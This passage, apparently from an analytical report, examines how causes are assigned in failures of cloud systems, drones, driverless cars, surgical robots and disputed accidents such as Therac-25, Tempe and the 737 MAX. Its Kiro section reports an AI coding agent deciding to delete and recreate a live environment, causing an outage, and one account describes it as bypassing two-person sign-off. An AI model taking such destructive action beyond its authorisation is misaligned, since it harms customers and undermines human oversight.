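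Tang and colleagues describe these failures as an emerging problem. Xu and Sun (2024), in *Cross-System Interaction Failures*, give a reason to expect more of them. Engineers increasingly build cloud services from many small programs, so each program becomes simpler while the connections between them become more complex. This matches Perrow's idea of interactive complexity. But nobody had counted the category before, so the 20% can't show a rise. Gunawi's label for problems that spread from one service to another made up 8% of the labels, but that figure isn't comparable because it includes cases in which the other service had broken down. The failure involving the mail program and its database in the 2003 study would probably have qualified as an interaction failure, but the study counted it as a software fault under the first-component rule.

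### Overloads that outlast their cause

Some interactions also keep an outage going after the original problem has gone. Bronson, Charapko and colleagues named these metastable failures in a paper whose abstract is reproduced in Tanglao's *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2022). They can happen without any hardware failure, configuration error or software bug, and the root cause is often a feature that makes the system more efficient or reliable. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, illustrate the process with a "retry storm":

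1. A service can handle 1,000 requests per second, and its users send 700.
2. A temporary disturbance reduces its capacity to 600, so some requests get no answer in time.
3. The users' software sends requests again, and the load rises to 1,400 per second.
4. The disturbance ends and capacity returns to 1,000. The load is still 1,400, so requests keep failing and the software keeps repeating them.

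In step 3 the load doubles, as if the software sent every request twice. On that assumption, the service can't recover until users send fewer than 500 requests per second, because the doubled load would otherwise exceed its capacity, even though it was handling 700 normally before the disturbance. Engineers must therefore remove the trigger and also either cut the load or stop the retries.

AT&T's long-distance telephone network had a similar failure in 1990, which Kuhn attributes to interactions between systems working to keep their information about a failed switch consistent. According to *All Circuits are Busy Now*, almost half of all calls failed for nine hours, and the network stabilized only late in the evening, when traffic was light enough.

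A retry storm has no obvious place in the older classifications. Kuhn's overload category was for demand that exceeded the designed capacity, but in a retry storm the system creates much of the demand itself. Gunawi's label for traffic load covers both these "recovery storms" and surges of real users, such as those on New Year's Eve. A brief disturbance like the one in step 2 can't explain a long outage, so it is hard to call it the primary cause. The retry rule isn't clearly a design flaw either, because retrying is useful when a single request gets lost.

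Huang and colleagues found that four of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service over a decade were metastable. They also collected 22 incidents from 11 organisations across the industry, according to Metadata's *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*. These figures can't be added to Tang's 20%, because Tang also examined 15 Amazon outages and the same outage could be counted in both.

Metastable failures account for a large share of Amazon's worst outages, four in 15, but they are rare overall. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), by researchers at Amazon, reports that automatic recovery mechanisms prevent or limit the vast majority of failures in the public cloud. As in aviation, the records leave out these successes, which far outnumber the accidents.

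Metadata suggests that operators of large services have already protected them against the obvious failures, and that these harder ones remain. If so, interactions would account for a growing share of major outages without becoming more frequent, but none of these studies gives the rates needed to check. In *CSnake*, Qian, Tan and Zhang (2026) look for interaction failures before they happen. They introduce faults into a system and piece together how one fault could lead to another until the chain sustains itself.

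## Drones, driverless cars and surgical robots: causes when the machine acts

A person's share of the work is easier to see in machines that move than in cloud software. A surgical robot moves only when the surgeon moves its controls. Most drones have a pilot on the ground, who may steer by hand or just choose a route, and a driverless car has nobody at the wheel. Recorded operator error does not become steadily less common from surgical robots to drones to driverless cars, as it would if autonomy alone determined the recorded causes. This is mostly because different people compile the records and count different things.

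### Military drones and the landing problem

In *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, Williams (2004) sorted accidents involving five models of American military drone by cause, sometimes recording several causes for one accident.

| Drone | How people flew it | Accidents | Human factors | Aircraft failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | Joystick, pedals and a forward camera | 12 | 67% | 42% |
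| Hunter | By hand for takeoff and landing, with knobs in between | 32 | 47% | 50% |
| Global Hawk | Whole flight programmed in advance | 3 | 33% | 33% |
| Pioneer | By hand for landing, with autopilot, knobs or joystick in between | 239 | 28% | 65% |
| Shadow | Launcher, menus and an automatic landing system | 24 | 21% | 42%, plus 25% for the landing system |

The Predator, which pilots fly much like an ordinary aircraft, has the highest share of accidents involving human factors, and the Shadow, which lands itself, has the lowest. The Pioneer's share is only 28%, although its pilots also landed it by hand. The samples differ too, since Williams had only the most serious Predator accidents, which typically destroyed the aircraft or cost at least $1 million. There were only 12 of these, so each one changes the Predator's share by about eight percentage points.

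The Hunter and the Shadow are easier to compare because their accidents come from the same Army database. To land a Hunter, a pilot stood beside the runway with a controller like a model aircraft's. When the drone flew towards the pilot, left and right were reversed. These pilots' landing errors were involved in seven of the Hunter's 32 accidents (22%). The Shadow used an automatic landing system instead, which failed in six of its 24 accidents (25%). With automation, landing problems were therefore involved in about the same share of accidents but were classified as machine failure instead of human factors. Williams doesn't give the number of landings, so the automatic system may have been much safer than the pilots or much less safe.

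"Human factors" is also a wider category than operator error, because Williams included poor displays and alarms. The Global Hawk's one human-factors accident was arguably not an operator error. The aircraft had landed at an alternate airport, and its crew told it to taxi. They did not know that a bug in the mission-planning software had set the taxi speed there to 155 knots. The aircraft accelerated, failed to make a turn and ran off the runway. Williams classed this under human factors because the planning process was so complicated, but a software bug is a design flaw.

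The crash of a Fire Scout, a Navy helicopter drone, resembles the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Ground handlers had damaged the drone's antennas, and its altimeter read two feet while it was hovering at 500. When commanded to land, it descended two feet, registered a landing and shut off its engine, as its designers had intended it to do after landing. The investigation attributed the crash to human error by the ground handlers. A different investigator could have asked why a single false reading was enough to stop the engine.

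Emergent interaction has no heading in this classification either, though Williams describes a good example. A Shadow was damaged when its landing system failed, and the crew sent a command to stop its engine. The damaged antenna never received it, so the ground station's software kept the command pending. The station then took control of a second Shadow that was coming in to land. The second aircraft received the pending command, stopped its engine and crashed. Williams recorded a procedural error, because the crew had skipped items on the handover checklist, and a display problem, because nothing clearly showed them that the command was still pending.

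Other analysts of US military drones got very different percentages. A Pentagon office attributed 17% of mishaps to human factors. Manning and colleagues, whose Army figures Williams cites, found human error in 18 of 56 accidents (32%). Tvaryanas and colleagues (2005) found human factors in 60% of 221 mishaps across the services.

Part of the gap comes from the coding scheme. Tvaryanas and colleagues used HFACS, which has four levels, from operators' unsafe acts up to organisational influences. A management decision can therefore make a mishap count as "human" even if the pilot did nothing wrong. Totals also depend on which aircraft are in the sample. Williams thought the five drones' controls differed too much for a combined analysis to make sense. Combining his counts gives 31% for human factors, but only because three-quarters of the accidents involved the Pioneer.

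Some evidence suggests that the main cause of Predator mishaps shifted over time from equipment problems to human error. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a talk on the drone's growing mishap rate by Robert Nullmeyer, a psychologist assisting the Air Force Research Laboratory. He said that equipment problems were the primary factor from 1997 to 2006, but that human error caused 83% of more recent mishaps. However, Williams had already found human factors in eight of the 12 serious Predator accidents he reviewed, all from 1999 to 2003. The two analysts probably counted differently, so the size of the shift is hard to judge.

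### Civil drones and cheap parts

Wild and colleagues (2016) compared 152 civil drone accidents and incidents from 2006 to 2015 with European figures for airlines over roughly the same decade. Equipment problems accounted for 64% of the drone events, while human factors accounted for 75% of the airline events. Just under a third of the drone events involved a lost radio link.

Drone pilots do not necessarily make fewer mistakes than airline pilots. Large airliners have triplicate systems, so a broken part rarely leads to an accident, and people's mistakes cause a larger share of the accidents that still happen. Spare machines had the same effect at the internet services that Oppenheimer and colleagues studied. Most drones have no such backup. Wild and colleagues therefore want regulators to work on airworthiness and radio links as well as pilot licences. That seems sensible, although their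 sample includes only the cases they could find in public databases, and drone operators did not have to report every accident.

In Britain, two sources differ on the main cause of drones going out of control. In *A human factors accident analysis framework for UAV loss of control*, El Safany and Bromfield (2025) analysed official investigation reports from 2015 to 2021, nearly all of them about drones that went out of control. They treated the first thing that went wrong as the cause and everything after it as a contributing factor. Manufacturing failures were the cause in 34% of accidents and operator error in 6%. Operator error made up a larger share of contributing factors, at 14%. But the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, says human error caused over 30% of the loss-of-control events reported in 2021, more than any other factor.

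The samples differ. The regulator's figure covers only 2021, when eight of the study's 64 accidents happened, and it includes reports that operators must file themselves. The two sources may also label causes differently. One of the regulator's examples of human error is a pilot who fails to attach a propeller correctly, while El Safany and Bromfield mention detached propellers when they discuss manufacturing failures. An analyst could put a propeller that comes off in flight under either heading, depending on whether they ask who fitted it or why it was so easy to fit badly.

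In 55% of these accidents the pilot did not try to recover the drone, because there was too little time, the drone was out of sight or no warning had appeared. El Safany and Bromfield see this as a sign that operators depend heavily on automation. Half of the pilots had no more than 10.5 hours on that type of drone, so inexperience is another possible explanation. Failing to react to a fault that the controls didn't display is hard to call an error.

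The depth of an investigation also affects which causes are identified in drone accidents. *Identifying Human Factor Causes of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Safety Occurrences* (2025) reviewed 290 Australian drone reports from 2008 to 2019 and found human factors to be a leading cause in 100 of them. The researcher who coded these cases with HFACS attributed none of them to supervisors or organisations. But investigators had examined only ten of the 290 events, and the pilots themselves had reported the rest. A pilot's short report is unlikely to discuss organisational factors such as the employer's training budget.

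### What the 94% figure measured

Supporters of driverless cars often say that human error causes 94% of road crashes. The number comes from a 2015 report by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey*. Between 2005 and 2007, researchers went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes and looked for a "critical reason", normally one per crash. They defined this as the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact, which is often the last failure in the chain. They assigned it to the driver in an estimated 94% of crashes, to the vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%. The rest were unknown.

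NHTSA warns in the same document that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" or as a finding of fault. Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) objects that people quote the number without this warning. The rule tends to assign the critical reason to the driver, much as Boeing tended to assign primary causes to the crew. If a driver looks away just before a badly designed junction and crashes, the critical reason is assigned to the driver and the junction isn't counted in the total.

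The evidence for the 2% attributed to vehicles is even weaker, because the researchers didn't inspect vehicles in detail and mostly recorded faults visible from outside, such as worn tyres. Yet in a comment on a copy of the document in the Maine legislature's files, a resident uses the 2% to argue that safety inspections are useless.

Even if drivers did cause 94% of crashes, automation might not prevent them all, because the software can also make mistakes. The IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, estimated in *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) that driverless cars might prevent only about a third of crashes if they drove too much like people.

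The researchers took more than 5,000 crashes from the same survey and imagined that every vehicle was self-driving. They assumed that such cars would prevent only the crashes caused exclusively by perception errors or involving an incapacitated driver (IIHS, 2020). Perception errors accounted for nearly one in four crashes and incapacitated drivers for another 10%, according to Gardner Business Media's *IIHS*. Most of the others involved a decision, such as driving too fast for the conditions, or a badly executed swerve, and a car with perfect sensors could still do either.

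Slashdot's *Self-Driving Cars Would Only Prevent a Third of America's Crashes, Study Finds* reports that Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a group of self-driving companies and researchers, disputed this assumption, objecting that the study was wrong about which crashes automated cars could prevent. A car that always obeys the speed limit should avoid some crashes that have nothing to do with perception. But a co-author, Jessica Cicchino, said the goal was to show what would happen if designers didn't deal with issues such as speeding. The one-third figure is therefore an estimate of what better sensing and constant alertness would achieve without better decisions, rather than a forecast.

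### Crashes, disengagements and Waymo's comparison

Since June 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that occur while an automated system is in use or shortly afterward. The first summaries, from June 2022, covered about ten months and listed 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, which a person has to supervise, and 130 involving more fully automated cars.

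These counts can't show which kind of car was safer, because NHTSA had no matching record of miles driven. They also depend on how companies find out about crashes. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes, but its cars send data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers may hear of a crash only if a customer complains. The reports describe what happened but don't assign a cause, so anyone who wants to know what share of crashes involved design flaws has to classify the causes independently.

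California required companies testing autonomous cars to report "disengagements", in which the software gave up control or the test driver took over. Accident databases usually don't record how often people stepped in. Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, analysed 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents over about 1.1 million miles. They attributed 64% of the disengagements to the machine-learning systems that interpret the car's surroundings and decide how to drive.

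That is about 127 disengagements per accident, but test drivers didn't necessarily prevent 127 accidents for each one that happened. Drivers often took over as a precaution, and companies differed in what they reported. A company that told its drivers to take over early would have had a worse record than one that told them to wait, even if its testing was safer. The disengagement reports still show how the recorded cause can depend on what the supervisor does. If the driver steps in, a software problem is recorded and there is no accident, but if the driver doesn't, the accident may be recorded as the driver's error, as the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, was.

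Favarò and colleagues (2017) examined 26 early crashes from California's collision reports and found that the most common type was a rear-end collision, usually with a conventional car running into an autonomous one. Under the usual rule, the driver behind is at fault, so human error still appears in the records of driverless cars because other people are on the road. But if the autonomous car braked where a human driver would have kept going, the crash also came from a mismatch between how the two cars were driven. Changing how the autonomous car brakes might then prevent more of these crashes than urging the drivers behind it to take more care.

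The most useful evidence on safety compares crash rates. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This comparison counts injury crashes whatever their cause, so it avoids most of the arguments about how causes are coded.

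Waymo did this analysis itself, and the result depends on what it counts as a comparable driver. But even if it had overestimated the human crash rate by a factor of two, its cars would still have had 64% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's reported reduction is also much larger than the insurers' figure of one third. The two figures cover different kinds of crashes, but the gap suggests that Waymo's cars see better and also avoid some bad decisions.

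The 82% doesn't show what caused the remaining crashes. Because the car has no driver, few of them can count as operator error on Waymo's side, apart from mistakes by remote staff. Design flaws and other road users will therefore make up nearly all the recorded causes, however good the software becomes.

### When every car has the same fault

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars kept running on city streets.

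Human drivers also misread road closures, but one driver's mistake is a poor predictor of what the next driver will do. Waymo's cars share software, so a closure that confuses one may confuse the next. In Phoenix in December 2023, two Waymo cars made the same mistake within minutes of each other. Both hit the same pickup truck, which a tow truck was pulling at an odd angle, because the software wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. Waymo recalled the software.

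Shared faults make a good safety record harder to interpret. If 1,000 human drivers pass each new construction site and 1% of them misread it, there are about ten errors every time. If 1,000 identical driverless cars pass instead, and their software has a 1% chance of misreading any given site, either all of them misread it or none do. Both groups average ten errors per site. But after 50 sites the human drivers will have made about 500 errors, while the fleet has a 61% chance (0.99 to the power of 50) of having made none, even though all 1,000 cars could misread the next site.

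Real cars don't behave this uniformly, because light and traffic vary, and a company can stop its fleet after the first few mistakes. The example still shows why counting miles alone can make the evidence look stronger than it is. A million miles on familiar streets reveal less about a fleet's rare faults than fewer miles in many different situations.

Shared faults also distort counts of causes. If five cars enter the same closure because of one design flaw, a database of incidents will count that flaw five times. A database of crashes will leave it out, because the cars hit nothing. For the same reason, incidents like those on the California freeway wouldn't affect Waymo's comparison of injury crashes, even if the comparison covered November.

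A software update can correct every car in a fleet, whereas human drivers have to be retrained one at a time. But engineers have to find the fix first. According to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), one of the two recalls that Waymo had issued by the end of November had no fix yet. Until a fix exists, the company has to keep its cars out of situations they can't handle or accept the risk across the whole fleet.

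### Surgical robots and the forms people fill in

Typical surgical robots have very little autonomy. The surgeon sits at a console, and the robot's arms copy the surgeon's hand movements through small cuts in the patient. One would therefore expect the surgeon to cause most recorded problems.

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh et al., 2016) found nearly the opposite in 10,624 reports made to the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), from 2000 to 2013. About 76% were reports of device malfunctions, 13% of injuries and 1.4% of deaths. Burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into the patient in 14.7% of the reports, instruments gave off electrical arcs in 10.5%, and instruments moved or operated unintentionally in 8.6%. In about a tenth of the events, the surgical team interrupted the operation to restart the robot, switch to another technique or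 reschedule.

But the FDA's database exists to collect problems with devices. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain events, while reports from doctors and patients are voluntary. A surgeon who cuts the wrong vessel with a robot that works perfectly has little reason to file a device report, and the hospital may record the injury as a complication of surgery. The 76% also doesn't measure the machine's share of the harm. Many malfunctions hurt nobody, and "injury" and "death" describe what happened to the patient rather than what went wrong, so an injury report may leave the cause open.

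Alemzadeh and colleagues also found that reported injuries and deaths stayed at roughly 83 per 100,000 procedures, even as hospitals used the robots far more often. Heart, chest, head and neck operations had more than twice as many injuries, deaths and switches to other techniques per procedure as gynaecology and urology, where surgeons use robots most. The difference may reflect harder operations, less practice with the robot, or both.

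Underreporting makes even the steady rate uncertain. If hospitals reported half of all injuries in the early years and three-quarters in later years, a constant reported rate would mean the true rate had fallen by a third. Alemzadeh and colleagues recommend better reporting as well as better-designed robots.

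## Accidents whose cause was disputed

Accident databases usually hold one entry per accident and rarely show whether anyone disagreed about the cause. In the four cases below, manufacturers, investigators, prosecutors or journalists explained the same events differently, so the recorded cause would depend on whose explanation the coder copied.

The cases also allow a test of the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's claim, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame and protecting the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

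### The Therac-25 overdoses, 1985–87

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam about 100 times stronger, and a turntable had to move a metal target and a filter into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could get a massive overdose. This happened to six patients, although only 11 machines were installed.

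In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) had to piece together the history from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files because nobody officially investigated the accidents, as Leveson later noted in *Medical Devices*. AECL's explanation changed from one overdose to the next.

| Overdose | AECL's explanation at the time |
|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | The fault that the hospital's physicist asked about was not possible |
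| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | Probably a faulty switch that sensed the turntable's position |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Neither the machine nor an operator could have caused the injury |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | An overdose was impossible, but the hospital might have an electrical problem |
| Tyler, April 1986 | A software fault, once the hospital had reproduced it |
| Yakima, January 1987 | A different software fault |

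The Hamilton explanation itself did harm. AECL could not reproduce the switch failure and later told the FDA that it could only suspect the cause. But it redesigned the switch system and told hospitals that this had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn three months later, the staff ruled out a malfunction partly because of that figure. They X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes, then recorded the cause as unknown.

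In the first Tyler overdose, the operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons, then moved the cursor back up and corrected it. The screen showed that the beam was ready, so she started the treatment. The machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain, and its display indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. Pauses were routine, so she pressed the key to continue. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the beam hit him again. The operator was outside the shielded room and couldn't see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The patient died five months later.

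Three weeks after that accident, another patient at Tyler received a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault. It depended on how fast she typed, and AECL's engineer couldn't reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. If the operator corrected the mode and returned to the bottom of the screen within that time, one part of the program moved the turntable into position for electrons while another kept the beam settings for X-rays.

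The 1987 overdose at Yakima was caused by a different bug. The program used a counter to decide whether to check the turntable, and it skipped the check when the counter was zero. The counter returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator pressed "set" at that moment, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the Tyler bug too. At a teaching clinic in Chicago, new students kept blowing the machine's fuses by editing the treatment screen in unusual ways. No patient was hurt, because separate hardware interlock circuits kept the beam off. AECL left out many of these interlocks when it designed the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The company's 1983 safety analysis had not considered programming errors.

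A researcher classifying the Therac-25 accidents from AECL's statements in early April 1986 would have recorded one switch failure and no other accidents. A year later, the same researcher could have recorded three overdoses caused by two software bugs and three whose cause nobody could establish. Someone who treated the missing interlocks as the cause could reasonably classify all six as design flaws.

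The last option is the most useful for prevention. Leveson and Turner think it is misleading to blame a software error and stop there, because "there will always be another bug". The second Yakima accident supports their view. Correcting the Tyler bug would not have fixed the counter, but a circuit that cut off the beam after one excessive pulse would have limited the harm from either fault. An AECL manager told the FDA that the changes planned after Tyler, which included such a circuit, would have prevented the 1987 overdose if AECL had installed them in time.

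### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving software was driving itself along a test route in Tempe, Arizona, with an operator behind the wheel. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk, and the car hit and killed her. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence, in seconds before the impact:

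- **About 6:** The operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, looked down.
- **5.6:** The software detected Herzberg. It classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it did not predict her path correctly.
- **1.2:** The software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could only soften a crash, so it left the response to the operator.
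- **About 1:** The operator looked up.
- **0.02:** She began to steer. The car was travelling at 39 mph.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators weakly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. It also listed as contributing factors Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

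The NTSB covered the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian in separate findings, not in the probable cause or the contributing factors. In those findings, it criticised Uber for not managing the risk of this limitation and for switching off Volvo's own emergency braking. Uber said it could not build its system on top of Volvo's, according to Streetsblog. The NTSB reasoned that an experimental system will have failures, so safety depends on the backups. It named the failure of the operator, who was the main backup, as the probable cause.

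A database of primary causes would therefore record Tempe as operator error. A database of contributing factors would add management, regulation and the pedestrian, but might still omit any software fault. Yet Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. By that account, correcting the software would have prevented the accident even with a distracted operator, so a design flaw was also a cause.

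The operator's lapse was also predictable. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, pointed out that she had driven the same route 73 times without a crash. She spent 34% of the final trip looking at her phone. Uber originally put two people in each car but cut this to one less than five months before the crash. Its cameras could have shown whether operators were using their phones, but it rarely checked the recordings.

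The NTSB addressed two of its six recommendations to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle agencies and one to Uber. None was about punishing or retraining operators. Someone who used the probable cause to decide where to spend money would have chosen different priorities from those the investigators recommended.

Legal blame is a matter for prosecutors, not the NTSB. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

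### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled with its nose high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On 29 October 2018, a miscalibrated sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer. The aircraft then dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before. With help from an extra pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that MCAS controlled and landed safely.

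On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines flight gave false readings soon after takeoff from Addis Ababa. The crew switched off the motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but they were flying too fast to move the trim wheel, the manual alternative. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

Indonesian investigators published their final report on the Lion Air crash in 2019, and Ethiopian investigators published theirs on the second crash in 2022. The NTSB took part in both investigations because Boeing is an American company. The agency made recommendations on certification in 2019 and published its objections to the Ethiopian report in 2022.

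| Investigators | Design | Crew response | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | MCAS was vulnerable because it relied on one sensor | A contributing factor, partly because the situation was so difficult | Boeing's assumptions about pilots' reactions followed industry guidelines but were wrong |
| Ethiopian | Repeated MCAS commands were the probable cause | Not part of the probable cause | Training for pilots moving to the new model was inadequate |
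| NTSB | MCAS belonged in the probable cause | The crew's handling of trim and engine thrust belonged there too | Boeing had not tested how pilots would react to MCAS and several alarms at once |

The Indonesian report lists nine contributing factors, including the sensor's faulty repair and missing entries in the maintenance log, but doesn't identify one main cause, so a coder who needed a single cause would have to pick one. The coder would record a design flaw from the Ethiopian report, and both a design flaw and an operator error from the NTSB's version. In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives put much of the emphasis on certification, concluding that Boeing had concealed important information and that the FAA had supervised the company far too weakly.

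The Ethiopian government owns the airline and Boeing is a major American manufacturer, so each country's position was convenient for it, though that doesn't make either position wrong. The Lion Air crew who landed safely showed that pilots could save the aircraft, which supports the NTSB's point about crew response. But that crew had an extra pilot to help, and the design was poor if pilots needed such help to save the aircraft.

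I think these accidents are better attributed to a design flaw than to emergent interaction. Letting one sensor trigger repeated dives was a fault in one part, and Boeing's later change, which makes MCAS compare both sensors, would probably have prevented both crashes. An analyst could still call the accidents emergent interactions, because a bad sensor set off MCAS and several alarms together and the pilots had to work out which mattered.

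### Amazon's Kiro agent, 2025

In mid-December 2025, customers in one region of mainland China lost access to AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending on Amazon's cloud. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), published in the Financial Times, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

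Amazon confirmed the outage to Reuters but rejected this explanation. In its public reply, Amazon attributed the "brief" interruption to "user error", "not AI", and specifically to misconfigured access controls. It did not say how long the interruption lasted or address the reported deletion. The company told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

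The two accounts agree that an engineer was using Kiro with permissions that were too broad, but they differ over whether the agent's choice or the engineer's access should count as the cause. They also differ over whether there was a second outage. Amazon called the claim that there was one "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, outside its cloud business.

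Amazon argued that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or with manual changes. A person with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, but this doesn't show that a person would have done so. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures that would allow a comparison.

What Amazon called "user error" is operator error as this report defines it if the engineer gave Kiro the wrong access that day. If someone had set up the role incorrectly months earlier, the fault existed before anyone used the agent and is closer to a design flaw. It is unclear from Amazon's statements who configured the role or when.

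Amazon's remedy also suggests a design flaw. The company introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which would catch a bad change whether a person or an agent proposed it. Although neither side used the label, I would record a design flaw in how Amazon gave the agent access, with the agent's decision and the engineer's oversight as contributing factors.

The public record is closer to the press account than to Amazon's. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) includes Amazon's denial in its description, but an automatic classifier coded the main cause as "AI" and the type of problem as a lack of capability or robustness. An analyst who downloaded only the codes would not see that the cause was disputed.

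Retellings can also change who seems to be at fault. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of agent failures, says in its introduction that Kiro "bypassed the two-person sign-off", which suggests that the agent evaded a rule. In the Financial Times account, the engineers didn't need the usual approval, and The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) attributes the excess access to human error. A coder who read only the study would have more reason to blame the agent.

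Before a meeting in early 2026 about a later series of Amazon outages, an internal document listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but someone deleted the reference, according to press reports that Fortune (2026) summarised. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its systems had let a user error have too broad an impact. That explanation names both an operator error and a design flaw, but a database that allows only one cause would probably record just the operator error.

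### Does blame settle on the nearest human?

The Tempe crash fits Elish's claim most closely. The operator has a criminal conviction, while Uber, which had removed her colleague and switched off the Volvo's automatic braking, faced no charges. But the claim is about people with little control, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. She also knew that Uber banned phone use while driving. She deserved part of the blame. The problem is that only she was prosecuted, although the NTSB also criticised Uber and Arizona at length.

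In the Kiro case, Amazon's explanation, "user error, not AI error", fits the claim well because it protects a product that Amazon sells. But the incident database and much of the press blamed the agent. Amazon didn't publicly name an engineer, so no identifiable person took the blame.

The 737 MAX accidents fit the pattern of blaming the nearest person only at first. In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive said that the pilots had not completely followed the company's procedures. But regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and in 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a US criminal charge. Prosecutors tried one individual, a Boeing technical pilot who had dealt with the FAA about training, and a jury acquitted him. Even if he was a scapegoat, he worked far from the cockpit and was not the person nearest the accidents.

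The Therac-25 is the clearest counterexample to the pattern of manufacturers blaming operators. Its manufacturer, AECL, explicitly ruled out operator error at Yakima. At Tyler it suggested an electrical problem, although the operator had mistyped the mode and continued after an error message, which would have made her easy to blame. One possible reason is that blaming an operator would have meant admitting that the machine could deliver an overdose, while denying that an accident had happened protected the technology better.

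In the three cases where someone blamed the nearest human, the designers had relied on that person as a safeguard. Uber expected its operator to brake, Boeing expected pilots to recognise and stop MCAS, and Kiro by default waits for a person's authorisation. The Therac-25's operators couldn't play that role, because the display indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. This suggests a narrower version of Elish's claim, that people blame the nearest human mainly when the design gave that person the last chance to intervene. Four cases chosen because they were disputed can't show how often this happens. Experiments are a better test, because researchers can change one detail of an accident and ask people to assign the cause.

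## Experiments on how investigators, coders and the public assign causes

If people tend to blame the nearest human, we would expect them to blame a human driver more than a machine that makes the same mistake. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) tested this with short descriptions of a car that hits and kills a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a backup driver that could override it, and each could be a person or a machine. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. The answers to the two questions were so similar that the researchers combined them.

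In one version, the main driver holds a safe course and the backup wrongly swerves into the pedestrian. Participants blamed whichever driver had swerved. In the first study, the average blame rating was about 82 for a machine that swerved and 86 for a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A driver who had held the safe course got about 20, so participants did not mainly blame a human who had done nothing wrong.

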